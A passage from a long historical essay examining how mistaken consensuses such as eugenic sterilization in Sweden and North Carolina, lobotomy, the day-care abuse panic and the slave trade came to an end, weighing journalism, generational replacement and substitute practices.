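Many Swedes objected that Zaremba had revealed nothing. The journalist Jan Guillou pointed out that left-wing magazines had debated the sterilizations in the 1970s and that his own television programme had covered them in the 1980s. Ingrid Elam, writing in Göteborgs-Posten, remembered being upset but not surprised by a novel about a disabled girl whom doctors sterilized by force. She wrote that people knew such things happened but didn't talk about them. Broberg and his colleague Mattias Tydén regretted that Dagens Nyheter had presented the articles as a revelation. They thought the real problem was that people had known so much for so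 long without anyone reacting.

These objections support the claim that reporters make facts impossible to avoid, though they would be a serious problem for the claim that reporters discover facts. Brown also describes the campaign against the slave trade as making facts impossible to avoid.

But Guillou's programme and the radio documentary were journalism too, and they had little effect. Broberg and Tydén suggested this was because earlier coverage had treated the sterilization programme as the work of racists who measured skulls, so the people who had actually run it did not feel accused. Zaremba accused the Swedish welfare state, and with it the Social Democrats who had governed for most of the century. A political scientist added that the timing was right, because welfare states across Europe were in crisis. Arne Ruth, the newspaper's editor-in-chief, told Gallagher it helped that Zaremba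 had grown up in communist Poland and was more suspicious of the state than most native Swedes.

The accusation was the weakest part of Zaremba's story. He called the sterilizations primarily a social democratic project and hinted at an affinity with Nazism. New Left Review argued that his obvious aim was to discredit the welfare state. It quoted Nils Roll-Hansen, who co-wrote the book Zaremba had relied on. Roll-Hansen called Zaremba's interpretation "altogether unreasonable" and noted that most Social Democrats had condemned Nazi racial policy in the 1930s. The laws also had cross-party support, and countries with very different governments had passed similar ones. Broberg and Tydén thought that an influential medical profession, great faith in science and the absence of Catholic opposition explained more than social democracy did.

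The press was careless with numbers as well. Many foreign reports said Sweden had forcibly sterilized some 60,000 people, and Gallagher's admiring profile repeats this. Broberg and Tydén estimated that about 20,000 of the 62,888 operations involved some form of coercion. They thought many of the other patients were poor women with large families who had applied because they could not easily get contraceptives or a legal abortion. Runcis, who had read the files, believed that most of the operations involved some kind of pressure. Zaremba replied that the moral judgment was the same whether there were 20,000 victims or 60,000. That may be so, but the larger figure counts women who wanted the operation as victims.

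In 2002 Tydén completed a doctoral thesis on the sterilizations. He found no support for the idea that officials had seen them as an integral part of the welfare state. This time the public showed little interest, and a reviewer in Svenska Dagbladet explained that the thesis lacked the dramatic plot of the 1997 articles.

### North Carolina's sealed files

Riddick grew up poor in a small town in eastern North Carolina. When she was thirteen, a man in his twenties raped her and threatened to kill her if she told anyone. She gave birth in 1968, at fourteen, in a hospital in nearby Edenton, and a doctor sterilized her straight afterwards. The petition for the operation called her "feebleminded" and promiscuous and mentioned reports that she had been out late at night. WRAL's *Proposed Bill Would Compensate Victims Of N.C. Sterilization Program* reports that her grandmother, who could not read,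 signed the consent form with an X. Riddick learned that she had been sterilized when she was nineteen and she and her husband wanted children. The American Civil Liberties Union helped her sue the state for $1 million, but she lost.

The Eugenics Board, a panel of five officials, had approved her operation. INDY Week, a local newspaper, reported that the board met once a month, accepted 90 percent of petitions and often decided a case within fifteen minutes without seeing the person. The board's records were closed to the public, so Riddick could describe what had happened to her but could not show how many others had been sterilized.

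The historian Johanna Schoen got access to the board's minutes in 1996, and the state archives later closed them again. Nelson and colleagues recount that in 2001 she approached The News & Observer in Raleigh, which showed little interest. The next year Kevin Begos of the Winston-Salem Journal called her, and she gave him everything she had, including summaries of about 8,000 petitions. The Journal published its five-part series, "Against Their Will", in December 2002. It reported that more than 2,000 of the victims were eighteen or younger and that the board had sometimes backdated approvals for operations doctors had already performed. Governor Mike Easley apologized within days.

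Compensation took much longer. A committee recommended help for survivors in 2003, but most of its proposals stalled for years. In July 2013 the legislature set aside $10 million, which made North Carolina the first state to compensate people it had sterilized. The scheme depended on the same archive as the newspaper series. Mary English told INDY Week that a doctor had her sign a blank sheet of paper and assured her he could easily reverse the procedure. The board had no record of her, apparently because the doctor had acted without it, so she would not qualify for compensation.

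### What 448 articles can show

Nelson and colleagues tried to find out whether the coverage had produced the apology and the compensation. They searched three North Carolina newspapers from 2000 to 2013 for the word "sterilization" and discarded readers' letters and articles about other subjects, which left 448 articles. The Journal published 283 of them.

| Years | Articles in the three papers | What the state did |
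|---|---|---|
| 2000–2001 | 3 | Nothing |
| 2002–2003 | 109 | Apologized, appointed a committee |
| 2004–2010 | 100 | Little |
| 2011–2013 | 236 | Approved compensation |

The study concludes that the pattern is "consistent with" the newspapers having helped the victims get compensation. This is probably too cautious about the apology. Hardly anyone had written about the programme for two years, then the Journal published 33 articles in eight days and the governor apologized. It is hard to think of another cause. However, the study dates the apology to 16 December and finds no articles in any of the three newspapers for the rest of that month. Newspapers would surely have reported an apology they had just obtained, so either the date is too late or the search missed some articles.

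The evidence that journalism led to compensation is much weaker. In 2011 a task force set up by a new governor heard survivors testify, and Thom Tillis, the speaker of the state House, publicly supported paying them. Reporters covered both events, so political action caused some of the increase in coverage. Larry Womble, a state legislator who had proposed compensation for years, said that the two previous speakers had never let his bills reach a vote. A change of speaker could therefore explain much of what happened in 2013. Nelson and colleagues did not compare North Carolina with another state. The 72 articles published in 2003 had also not been enough to get anyone paid.

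Womble's history is better evidence than the count. He learned about the programme in 2002 because the Journal called to ask whether he had heard of it. He then found that the sterilization law was still in force, and got it repealed in 2003.

### A study that was still running

Zaremba's articles appeared about 22 years after Sweden changed its law, and the Journal's series about 28 years after the Eugenics Board disbanded, so neither saved anyone from an operation. By then hardly anyone defended eugenics, and the politicians who apologized did so for what their predecessors had done.

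Reporters have sometimes exposed a wrong in time to stop it. In 1932 the US Public Health Service began to follow about 400 black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, to see what the disease did without treatment. Doctors claimed to be treating the men for "bad blood", and they kept withholding treatment after penicillin became the standard cure in the 1940s. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the Service in San Francisco, complained in 1966 and 1968. A panel of experts reviewed the study in 1969 and let it continue. Buxtun eventually gave documents to a reporter he knew, and Jean Heller of the Associated Press broke the story on 25 July 1972. The government ended the study that November.

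The Tuskegee study had also been reported openly. Its researchers had been publishing results in medical journals since 1936, and few of the doctors who read them objected. But the consensus behind the study was confined to a small part of the medical profession. The public had never shared it, so Heller only had to tell her readers that sick men were being deceived and left untreated, without having to persuade them that this was wrong.

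A reporter who described North Carolina's sterilizations in 1950 would have had a very different audience. For decades, the state's journalists helped maintain the consensus that one of their newspapers later exposed. In March 1947, supporters of the sterilization programme founded the Human Betterment League in Winston-Salem. One founder was a cousin of Gordon Gray, a former owner of the Winston-Salem Journal, and the day after the League was incorporated, the newspaper's editorial page carried favourable comments about sterilization. Newspapers across the state ran articles praising the programme, and the Journal was still promoting it in the 1970s. Its publisher apologized in 2002.

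### McMartin and the superpredators

Journalists also helped spread the day-care panic. In January 1990, just after the McMartin verdicts, David Shaw, the Los Angeles Times' media critic, published a four-part series on how reporters had covered the case. The series reflected badly on his own newspaper. According to *Modern Witch Hunts* (Loomis 1997), Shaw found that in six years the Times had never published a major investigation of the prosecution's case.

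In the Los Angeles Times' *Reporter's Early Exclusives Triggered a Media Frenzy* (1990), Shaw examines the work of Wayne Satz, the television reporter who broke the story in February 1984. Satz kept finding new allegations, and rival stations pressed their reporters to match him. One of those reporters recalled his news director watching Satz and saying, "we got killed again". Satz also had a relationship with the social worker who had interviewed many of the children, and he kept covering the story. But he reported the defendants' denials more often than his competitors did, and in 1986 he broadcast a long, sceptical analysis of the case.

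Satz's most revealing decision was not to tell his viewers about a failed search for evidence. Prosecutors claimed that the preschool was a front for child pornography, with "millions" of photographs and films. Satz and his team looked into the claim thoroughly and did not find a single picture. When Shaw asked about the decision, Satz called the question silly, saying that a television station lacks the powers of the police and that its failure to find pictures proved little. He agreed that he would have broadcast the story if he had found some, so his viewers could hear about evidence for the charge but not about an unsuccessful search for it.

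Other reporters hardly looked for evidence. Hechler (1991), in *Danger Ahead*, reports that the lead prosecutor told Shaw none of them had asked for corroboration of the pornography claim. ABC's national programme 20/20 called the preschool "a sexual house of horrors" (National Review, 1990). In the Washington Examiner's *Remember McMartin*, a writer recalls suggesting that the Times invite a psychiatrist to discuss whether the stories might be fantasies. The opinion page editor was horrified and refused.

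Loomis thinks that reporting routines explain much of this. Reporters treat a prosecutor's statement as news in itself, and many assumed that nobody would bring such terrible charges without strong evidence. Senator Joseph McCarthy had exploited the same habit in the early 1950s, because newspapers printed a senator's accusations whether or not they were true. In response, an association of American editors formally endorsed more interpretive reporting in 1955. Thirty years later, journalists had largely forgotten the lesson. The more sceptical early work on McMartin came from outlets with some distance from the case, such as the Washington Post and a newspaper in Memphis.

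Shaw found later coverage of McMartin almost as biased against the prosecution as earlier coverage had been against the defendants. Hechler noticed a similar split over the Kelly Michaels case in New Jersey. Dorothy Rabinowitz attacked the prosecution in Harper's, and Lisa Manshel defended it in a book. Both generalized about child abuse cases across the country, and Hechler found it hard to believe that they were describing the same trial. Rabinowitz was closer to the truth about Michaels, but a reader in 1991 would have had trouble knowing that.

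Newspapers were no more careful with the superpredator forecast. The Marshall Project searched 40 leading newspapers and magazines from 1995 to 2000 and found 281 uses of the word. More than three in five did not question the idea. The reviewers call their count non-scientific, and it treats a passing mention in a column the same as a cover story. It also overstates how sceptical journalists were, because the sceptical uses include letters from outraged readers. The Chicago Tribune reprinted DiIulio's article across its whole opinion page. Don Wycliff, who ran the editorial pages, could not recall many persuasive dissenters at the time. "It seemed to explain a lot of things," he said. In February 1998 the Tribune reported that the superpredators had not appeared in the predicted numbers.

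### Why newspapers doubted some stories and believed others

The same newspaper could both spread errors and expose them. The Los Angeles Times failed to investigate the McMartin case, then published Shaw's scathing account of that failure. It printed Zimring's refutation of the superpredator forecast, but it also used the word "superpredator" more often than any other major newspaper in The Marshall Project's count.

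The kind of evidence reporters had explains more. Zaremba, Begos and Heller worked from documents that the responsible institutions had written for their own use, as did the newspapers that sued for the opioid data. The early McMartin stories relied on what prosecutors said, and the superpredator stories on what a professor predicted. A clerk recording an operation in a confidential file has much less reason to exaggerate than an official trying to persuade a reporter.

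Even so, the reporters in Sweden may have been less sceptical than they look. Those who repeated that Sweden had forcibly sterilized 60,000 people had not checked the figure, just as the McMartin reporters had not checked the claim about the photographs. Both groups were quick to believe a story about hidden harm to helpless people, though only the Swedish story was largely true. If reporters readily believe such stories, journalism should do better against a consensus that overlooks a harm than against one that exaggerates it. A report that nothing happened at the preschool makes a poor headline, but Rabinowitz got around this by writing about a different victim, a young teacher whom the state had wrongly imprisoned.

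A document does not always expose a moral error, because people read it with the beliefs of their time. The petition that called Riddick promiscuous and feebleminded appalled readers in the 2000s, but the officials who approved her operation had taken it as proof that she needed it.

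## The view that practices end by replacement, not exposure

By the time the Winston-Salem Journal published its series in 2002, many of the officials who had approved sterilizations like Elaine Riddick's were dead or long retired. The people who now ran North Carolina had grown up with different ideas about what a state may do to a poor girl. Perhaps the series persuaded them so quickly because few of them held the old beliefs.

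On the replacement view, most mistaken consensuses end because their believers die or because a substitute makes the practice unnecessary. If that is right, courts, statisticians and reporters have been taking credit for defeating beliefs that were already disappearing.

### Planck's principle

Max Planck, the physicist who began quantum theory, wrote that a new scientific truth triumphs because "its opponents eventually die" and a new generation grows up used to it, not because the opponents are convinced. This claim, known as Planck's principle, has held up rather badly as a description of older scientists. Older geologists accepted plate tectonics sooner than younger ones, and age made little difference to how quickly scientists accepted Darwin's theory of evolution.

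Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2015), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a different version of the principle, about what happens to a field when its leader dies. They identified 452 scientists, from a list of 12,935 leading life scientists in the United States, who had died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61. They compared the small specialties these scientists had worked in with similar specialties whose leading scientists had not died.

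After a star scientist died, the star's collaborators published much less in the specialty, while the number of papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent on average. An unusually large share of the extra papers became highly cited, and many came from newcomers to the specialty. These newcomers seem to have stayed away earlier because they were reluctant to challenge a famous scientist, not because the star kept them out by controlling grants or journals. But fewer newcomers arrived where the star's close collaborators could still control funding or publication. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), a study of the rise of deep learning, also attributes resistance to new ideas more to the position and influence of established researchers than to their age.

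This is good evidence that one person's presence can hold back a field, but weak evidence about moral beliefs. Azoulay and his colleagues counted papers and citations, so they could not tell whether anyone had changed their mind. They also did not claim that the dead scientists had been wrong, and they warn against applying the result even to other sciences, such as particle physics, where researchers work in very different ways. Most moral consensuses have no single leading figure, and no one person's death could have opened up the question of slavery. The finding is more relevant to a medical practice with a famous champion, such as lobotomy.

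### Splitting a change in opinion

For a whole population, researchers can measure how much turnover contributes. Imagine a town with three generations of equal size. In 1990, 10 percent of the oldest generation approve of some practice, along with 30 percent of the middle generation and 50 percent of the youngest. Average approval is 30 percent. By 2010 the oldest generation has died, and a new one has grown up in which 70 percent approve. If nobody else has changed their mind, average approval is now

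(30 + 50 + 70) / 3 = 50 percent.

Approval has risen by 20 points through cohort replacement alone. Now suppose that approval also rose by 15 points within each of the two surviving generations. The average in 2010 is then

(45 + 65 + 70) / 3 = 60 percent.

Of the 30-point rise, 20 points still come from replacement. The other 10 come from people who changed their minds, since opinion shifted by 15 points among two-thirds of the town.

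Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, applied a regression version of this method to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. The share of respondents who said sexual relations between two adults of the same sex were "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8 percent in 1973 to 58.3 percent in 2018. About 27 percentage points of the rise came from change within cohorts and 17 from replacement. The two parts do not quite add up to the total because the method assumes straight-line trends.

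Between 1973 and 1991, overall acceptance hardly changed. The arrival of more accepting young people added 4.8 points, but acceptance within existing cohorts fell by 4.6. Between 2002 and 2018, acceptance within cohorts rose by 21 points, and replacement added another 8.2. Anyone who had looked only at young people's opinions in the 1970s would have predicted a slow, steady rise, which would have overestimated the change for two decades and then underestimated it.

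Part of the change that looks like replacement comes from other differences between new and old cohorts, such as education and religious attendance. When Kranjac and Wagmiller adjusted for differences like these, the contribution of replacement over the whole period fell by 46 percent.

### How often people change their minds

These figures come from a survey that mostly samples different people each time, which makes it hard to see whether individuals changed their minds. Support for same-sex marriage among Americans aged 18 to 34 rose from 47 percent in 2006 to 71 percent in 2014, but by then half the people in that age group were new to it. In a panel study, researchers avoid this problem by interviewing the same people again.

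Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used three panels from the General Social Survey, which questioned the adults in each panel three times over four years. Suppose a woman gives one answer in 2008 and a different one in 2010. If she has changed her mind, her 2010 answer should predict her 2012 answer better than her 2008 answer does. If she has a settled view and occasionally gives a stray answer, perhaps because she misread the question, the two earlier answers should predict it equally well.

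One example is a question about whether a woman pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of these changes had been noise, about half of those people, or 129, would have kept their new answer in the third interview, but 147 did. So only about 18 people, less than 1 percent of the sample, showed signs of a lasting change.

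Kiley and Vaisey repeated the exercise for 183 questions and scales. For about 40 percent, they found no evidence that anyone had made a lasting change. For most, the share of people who had was below 1 percent, and for none was it above 5 percent. Their follow-up, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley 2021), used a different statistical method and analysed each question separately in each panel, which gave 536 cases. Settled views explained the answers better in 71 percent of cases and lasting change in 16 percent. The rest were inconclusive.

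These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes to correct a consensus by persuading adults, but they may understate how much adults change. Small changes could add up over periods longer than four years. If 1 percent of people made a lasting change every two years, always in the same direction, 20 percent would have moved after four decades. The 2020 method also cannot detect a shift that moves everybody by the same amount, which is roughly what a national scandal might do. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) notes that longer panels have found lasting changes after major events in people's lives. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* covers 609 questions from five countries and finds that people change fairly often, but usually not by much.

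Gay rights were the most striking exception, with all six questions on the subject showing lasting individual change. Support for legalizing marijuana also grew a great deal in these years, but Kiley and Vaisey attribute that mainly to cohort replacement. A researcher could not have detected this difference from the two national trends alone.

### Same-sex marriage

Lee and Mutz (2018), in *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage*, followed 1,378 Americans from 2008 to 2016. Between one interview and the next, 16 to 29 percent changed their position, mostly towards greater support. Older people and Southerners shifted about as much as everyone else. Lee and Mutz compared each person's answers with their earlier ones, which rules out explanations based on fixed traits. People tended to become more supportive when they got to know someone gay, became less religious or gained education.

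People's own explanations are partly consistent with this. In a 2013 Pew Research Center poll, about a third of those who had changed their minds about same-sex marriage said it was because they knew someone who was gay, according to The Society Pages' *Same Sex Different Attitudes*. Over ten years, support had risen from 17 to 31 percent among Americans born between 1928 and 1945, and from 51 to 70 percent among those born after 1980.

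Some rough arithmetic shows why turnover could not have done this alone. About 4 million Americans reach adulthood each year, or 1.6 percent of all adults. Suppose that they are 39 points more supportive than the people who die, which was the gap between those two generations in 2013. Turnover then adds

0.016 × 39 ≈ 0.6 points a year.

Support for legal same-sex marriage rose from 27 percent in 1996 to 71 percent in 2022, according to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026). That is 1.7 points a year, nearly three times as fast.

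Support has since fallen to 65 percent. Turnover cannot explain the fall, because older, less supportive people have kept dying. Most of the decline is among Republicans, whose support dropped from 55 percent in 2022 to 37 percent in May 2026. Some of this may reflect changes in who calls themselves a Republican, but many people must have changed their minds back. This should worry anyone who thinks cohort replacement makes moral progress safe once the young have accepted it.

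Even where turnover accounts for most of the change, it does not explain where young people got their different views. A student who learned from her textbook in 1980 that homosexuality was not an illness did not need to change her mind, but the textbook reflected a change of view among psychiatrists. In such cases the evidence mattered because it persuaded people who had no earlier opinion to defend, and the population's average view caught up as they aged.

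### Pleasants on substitutes

In *The Structure of Moral Revolutions* (2018), the philosopher Nigel Pleasants studies how whole societies come to see a familiar practice as unjust. Borrowing from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, he treats these episodes as changes in a moral paradigm, a framework that people use to judge particular acts but seldom question.

His argument about slavery starts with the timing of abolition. Slavery existed for thousands of years, and nearly everyone thought it natural and unavoidable. Sustained moral criticism began only in the late eighteenth century, and within about a hundred years governments had abolished slavery across most of the Atlantic world. The suffering of slaves was no greater or more obvious in 1780 than in 1580. Slavery had been equally wrong all along, so its wrongness cannot explain why people turned against it when they did.

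Pleasants thinks people tolerated slavery because they had no idea that they could do without it, not because they didn't know it was wrong. Someone who believes that a society cannot function without slaves may pity them, as people pity the old and the sick, but will not see slavery as something to abolish. Once wage labour was common, people could imagine a prosperous economy without slaves, and moral criticism that would earlier have sounded utopian began to sound practical. On this account, criticism still matters, but it succeeds only when people can imagine an alternative and believe they can afford it.

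This fits Christopher Leslie Brown's account of Britons with uneasy consciences who did nothing. It also explains why defenders of the slave trade put so much effort into arguing that Britain would be ruined without it. But it is easy to judge after the event whether an alternative was "thinkable", by assuming that one was if the practice ended and that perhaps none was if it survived. Testing the idea requires evidence of whether an alternative was available that doesn't rely on whether the practice ended.

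The history of homosexuality as a psychiatric diagnosis counts against this view as a general rule. Psychiatrists could have dropped the diagnosis as easily in 1957 as they did in 1973, so the arrival of an alternative cannot explain the delay. A treatment for desperately ill people is a fairer test, because it is harder to give up.

### Lobotomy and its results

In 1935 the Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz and the surgeon Almeida Lima began operating on the frontal lobes of psychiatric patients. At first they injected alcohol to destroy the connecting fibres, but later they cut the fibres with a special instrument. Moniz called the operation a leucotomy, and British doctors kept the name. In the United States the neurologist Walter Freeman and the surgeon James Watts developed a more extensive version, the lobotomy.

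Freeman then took up a faster method, pushing a tool like an ice pick through the eye socket and sweeping it from side to side. *Evolution in the Treatment of Psychiatric Disorders* (Staudt, Herring and colleagues, 2019) reports that he used electric shock for sedation and worked without a surgeon, an anaesthetist or proper sterile technique. Watts refused to be involved. Freeman travelled the country and operated on thousands of people. In 1949 Moniz shared the Nobel Prize in medicine.

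Hospitals had reason to be interested in the operation because they were overcrowded and many of their patients had been ill for years and had not responded to anything else. Baur's history of the mental hospitals in Devon, England, *Family influence and psychiatric care* (2013), found that relatives also increasingly asked for the operation, especially after the radio reported Moniz's prize. Some moved a patient to another hospital when the superintendent refused.

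Hare (1952), in *The Results in 178 Cases of Prefrontal Leucotomy*, shows what the evidence of the time looked like. Edward Hare, a psychiatrist in Bristol, reported on every patient who had had the operation in the city's mental hospitals since 1941. Three-quarters had a diagnosis of schizophrenia. This was their condition after one year:

| Condition one year after the operation | Share of 178 patients |
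|---|---|
| Discharged, recovered | 9% |
| Discharged, relieved | 21.5% |
| In hospital, improved | 35% |
| In hospital, unchanged | 31% |
| Dead | 3.5% |

The success rate in this table is 9 percent, about 30 percent or about 65 percent, depending on what counts as success. The largest group of successes had not left hospital. Hare does not say what counted as "improved", and no grade recorded what a patient had lost. A man who had stopped shouting because he no longer cared about anything would presumably have counted as improved. Even the grades that look objective were applied loosely. Four of the patients in the "discharged, relieved" group had left against medical advice and were recorded in their notes as not improved, and two in the "unchanged" group had got worse.

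Hare knew about most of these problems. He cites a 1949 critique by the American psychiatrist Lawrence Kolb, who called labels such as "improved" vague, subjective and often second-hand. Kolb recommended instead using detailed case reports or simply recording whether patients were discharged. But Hare points out that discharge rates varied widely between hospitals and decades, and probably depended more on the staff's enthusiasm than on any treatment.

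He needed a comparison with similar patients who had not had the operation. He thought it was probably too late for one, because leucotomy had "already passed the stage" at which a controlled study was feasible, meaning that doctors already relied on it too much to test it. Without a comparison, he assumed that his patients would have stayed hopelessly ill if they had not had the operation. His own figures give some reason to doubt this. Among patients with schizophrenia, 41 percent of those who had been ill for less than two years left hospital within a year of the operation, compared with 7 percent of those ill for more than nine years. One would also expect roughly this difference if some of the recently ill had been going to recover anyway.

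Hare concluded that the operation was "on the whole of value". Five patients had died of it.

### Whether the drug or the evidence ended lobotomy

By then, criticism of lobotomy had been in print for several years. In 1948 the Swedish psychiatrist Gösta Rylander published interviews with patients' families, including a mother who felt that her daughter was there in body but that her soul was somehow lost. In 1949 Nolan Lewis, director of the New York State Psychiatric Institute, asked whether making a patient quiet was the same as curing him, and suggested that the main benefit was to the nurses. The Devon superintendent had cited that benefit in lobotomy's favor in 1943. Baur quotes him as saying that an improvement in such patients "relieves the nursing staff of very unpleasant duties".

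Chlorpromazine, the first antipsychotic drug, reached American and many British hospitals in 1954. It calmed severely disturbed patients without surgery, and within about a year American doctors had given it to some two million people. If the criticism ended lobotomy, the number of operations should have fallen before the drug arrived.

The counts are not good enough to settle whether criticism or chlorpromazine ended lobotomy, but they favour the drug. American surgeons performed about 500 lobotomies in 1946 and about 5,000 in 1949, which historians usually treat as the peak. So growth may have stopped five years before chlorpromazine arrived, and criticism may be part of the reason. But a survey had counted only about 18,600 operations by the middle of 1951, and the usual estimates of the American total are 40,000 to 50,000. If both figures are right, surgeons performed more than half of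 the country's lobotomies after the main criticisms had appeared. Baur reports over 10,000 operations in England and Wales between 1942 and 1954, an average of about 800 a year.

Staudt and colleagues mention both explanations. They describe professional criticism, unreported harm and growing public unease, but write that drugs "finally turned the tide". Some of the public unease came too late to explain much. They cite *One Flew Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, which appeared as a novel in 1962 and as a film in 1975.

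The better evidence also arrived late. In 1964 two Canadian doctors, Kenneth McKenzie and George Kaczanowski, published a five-year comparison of patients who had had a leucotomy with similar patients who had not. About the same number in each group had left hospital. Hare had thought such a study impossible, and by the time it came out hardly anyone needed persuading.

The Soviet Union banned lobotomy without a substitute in December 1950, when chlorpromazine was only a new compound in a French laboratory. Some Soviet psychiatrists had reported poor results and damaged patients, and officials declared the operation contrary to the principles of humanity. Ideology also contributed to the ban, because the government was then enforcing the theories of the physiologist Ivan Pavlov, and lobotomy did not fit them. Soviet surgeons had also done far fewer operations, so they had less to give up.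 Still, Soviet hospitals were crowded and short of treatments too, and they coped without lobotomy, so an alternative was not strictly necessary for ending it.

In the West, chlorpromazine and the evidence against lobotomy probably both helped end the practice. Before 1954, a psychiatrist who accepted the case against lobotomy had to tell families that he had nothing else to offer a patient whom electric shocks and insulin comas had failed to help. After 1954, he could accept the same case and offer the drug instead. Chlorpromazine added no evidence about what lobotomy did to people, but it removed a strong reason for ignoring the evidence that already existed. This is close to what Pleasants would predict, except that a workable alternative was not a precondition for criticism, though it made criticism much easier to accept.

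The drug did not stop everyone. In 1960 Freeman lobotomized a twelve-year-old boy, Howard Dully, whose stepmother found him difficult. He performed his last operation in 1967, on a woman who died of a brain haemorrhage, and the hospital then withdrew his permission to operate. He was 71 and never accepted that he had been wrong, so his case seems to roughly fit Planck's principle.

### Whether the slave trade had stopped paying

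If a substitute or a fall in profits ended the slave trade, the campaign described earlier mattered much less than its organizers thought. The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that slavery had helped to pay for Britain's industrial revolution and that industry then had no more use for it. After the United States became independent, the British sugar colonies lost an important source of cheap supplies. Their soil was wearing out, and their sugar cost more than that of French Saint-Domingue, now Haiti. British manufacturers wanted free trade and cheap sugar, and resented the planters' protected market. Williams admired some of the abolitionists, but he thought they succeeded because they were attacking an interest already in decline.

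Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977), whose title suggests that Britain committed economic suicide. He found no decline in the trade statistics before 1807. The British West Indies accounted for a larger share of Britain's overseas trade in the years around abolition than they had before the American Revolution. The slave revolt in Saint-Domingue in 1791 had ruined Britain's main competitor. British forces had captured Trinidad and part of the Guianas, where fertile land was plentiful and planters wanted as many slaves as they could get. In the 1790s British ships carried captives at close to the highest rate in the trade's history. The historian Roger Anstey estimated that slaving voyages returned about 10 percent on average, which was a good return, though much less than the fortunes of legend.

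Most historians now accept that the slave trade was still profitable when Parliament abolished it. Williams's account holds up better on some narrower points. Sugar prices fell sharply just before 1807 because the colonies were producing too much. Established planters in Jamaica had less reason than before to defend a trade that supplied new competitors with labour. In 1806 the abolitionists themselves appealed to self-interest, and avoided humanitarian arguments as far as they could, when they got Parliament to stop British merchants from supplying slaves to foreign colonies in wartime. That measure ended a large part of the trade.

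Turnover also played a part, though not the generational kind Planck described. The union with Ireland in 1801 added a hundred Irish members to the Commons, which had rejected Wilberforce's abolition motion in 1791. Many of them voted for abolition in 1804. The prime minister, William Pitt, favoured abolition but never made it government policy. After he died in January 1806, his successors did so, and in February 1807 the Commons voted for abolition by 283 to 16.

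Drescher's figures are a problem for Pleasants only if an alternative had to be equally profitable. Free workers could not produce sugar as cheaply, and when Britain freed its slaves in the 1830s, Jamaica's output fell by about half. But to abolish the slave trade, Parliament needed only a substitute for imported slaves, and the abolitionists had one. They pointed out that the enslaved population of North America was growing with little help from imports, and argued that Caribbean planters who could no longer buy replacements would have to treat their slaves well enough for them to have children. This made abolishing the trade thinkable, because members could tell themselves that the colonies would be fine, but abolishing only the trade left some 700,000 people enslaved in the British Caribbean.

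### What replacement leaves behind

Those 700,000 people illustrate the main objection to relying on replacement. When people give up a practice because something else serves the same purpose, they have no reason to ask whether the purpose was worthwhile or whether they judged the results properly. They keep the reasoning that led them into the error and can apply it to the substitute.

After emancipation, the planters still wanted cheap workers who could not leave. From 1838 they brought in labourers from India on contracts that usually lasted five years, and workers who broke them by being absent could go to prison. Unlike slaves, these workers had contracts that ended and children who were free, and many chose to stay. But recruiters deceived some of them about where they were going, and the government of India did not stop the system until 1917.

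Psychiatrists' enthusiasm for chlorpromazine followed a similar pattern. Heinz Lehmann, who introduced it to North American psychiatry, praised it as a possible pharmacological substitute for lobotomy. From 1954, doctors in Devon tried the drug, known there as Largactil, on almost all patients, whatever their diagnosis. Baur found that staff did not insist on it if a patient was "quiet and co-operative", but promptly gave it to anyone who became noisy or disruptive. The most disturbed patients could receive three or four times the recommended dose. The drug severely affected patients' movement, and they then needed other drugs to treat these effects.

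Chlorpromazine was a great improvement on lobotomy, because doctors could stop giving it and it helped many people with psychosis live outside hospital. Someone who cares mainly about the victims may think it hardly matters whether the doctors ever understood their mistake. A patient who was spared a lobotomy in 1955 was better off whatever her psychiatrist believed, but he was still likely to judge her treatment by how little trouble she caused on the ward.

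## Which signal came first, and which was enough

Each of the six accounts has a case that supports it. Crime figures refuted the superpredator forecast, protesters got psychiatrists to reconsider a diagnosis, and a new drug did much to end lobotomy. Choosing the right case can make any one channel look most important, so it is fairer to put all eight consensuses on one timeline. A question mark in the table marks a date that a historian could reasonably move by five years or more.

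| Consensus | First available signal | When and how people with influence heard it | What ended the practice | Years from available to heard | Years from heard to acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British slave trade | Captives' resistance, 1640s? | About 1791, from witnesses and muster rolls | Act of Parliament, 1807, under a new government | 150? | 16 |
| Sterilization, United States | George Mallory's letter, 1917? | Unclear | Programmes closed by the 1970s, for reasons that are unclear | ? | ? |
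| Sterilization, Sweden | Patients who resisted signing, 1930s? | 1970, from an official's review | New law, 1975 | 35? | 5 |
| Lobotomy, United States and Britain | Relatives' accounts, 1948? | Mid-1950s?, from medical critics | Chlorpromazine, together with the criticism | 6? | Up to 10? |
| Homosexuality as an illness | Hooker's study, 1957 | 1972–73, from protesters and a gay colleague | Trustees' vote, December 1973 | 16 | Less than 1 |
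| Day-care prosecutions | Children's first denials, 1983–84 | 1990, from the McMartin trials | Failed trials, appeals and new research, early 1990s? | 6 | 3? |
| Superpredator forecast | Falling arrests, 1996 | 2000–01, from government reports | Supreme Court rulings from 2012, in part | 5 | 11, and incomplete |
| Liberal opioid prescribing | Death certificates, 2002 | 2011, from the CDC | Pressure on doctors from about 2012, national guidance in 2016 | 9 | 1 to 5 |

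People directly involved, or their families, supplied the first signal in five of the eight rows. Studies or official figures supplied it in the other three. Courts and newspapers never did, because they mostly work with evidence that other people bring them.

The lags depend heavily on which signal counts as the first. If the first real signal against the slave trade was the evidence that Clarkson began collecting in 1787, the first lag shrinks from a century and a half to four years. The American sterilization row is mostly blank because it is hard to say when officials stopped believing in the practice. The newspaper series of 2002 can't supply that date, since North Carolina's board had disbanded about 28 years earlier.

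### Missing or ignored

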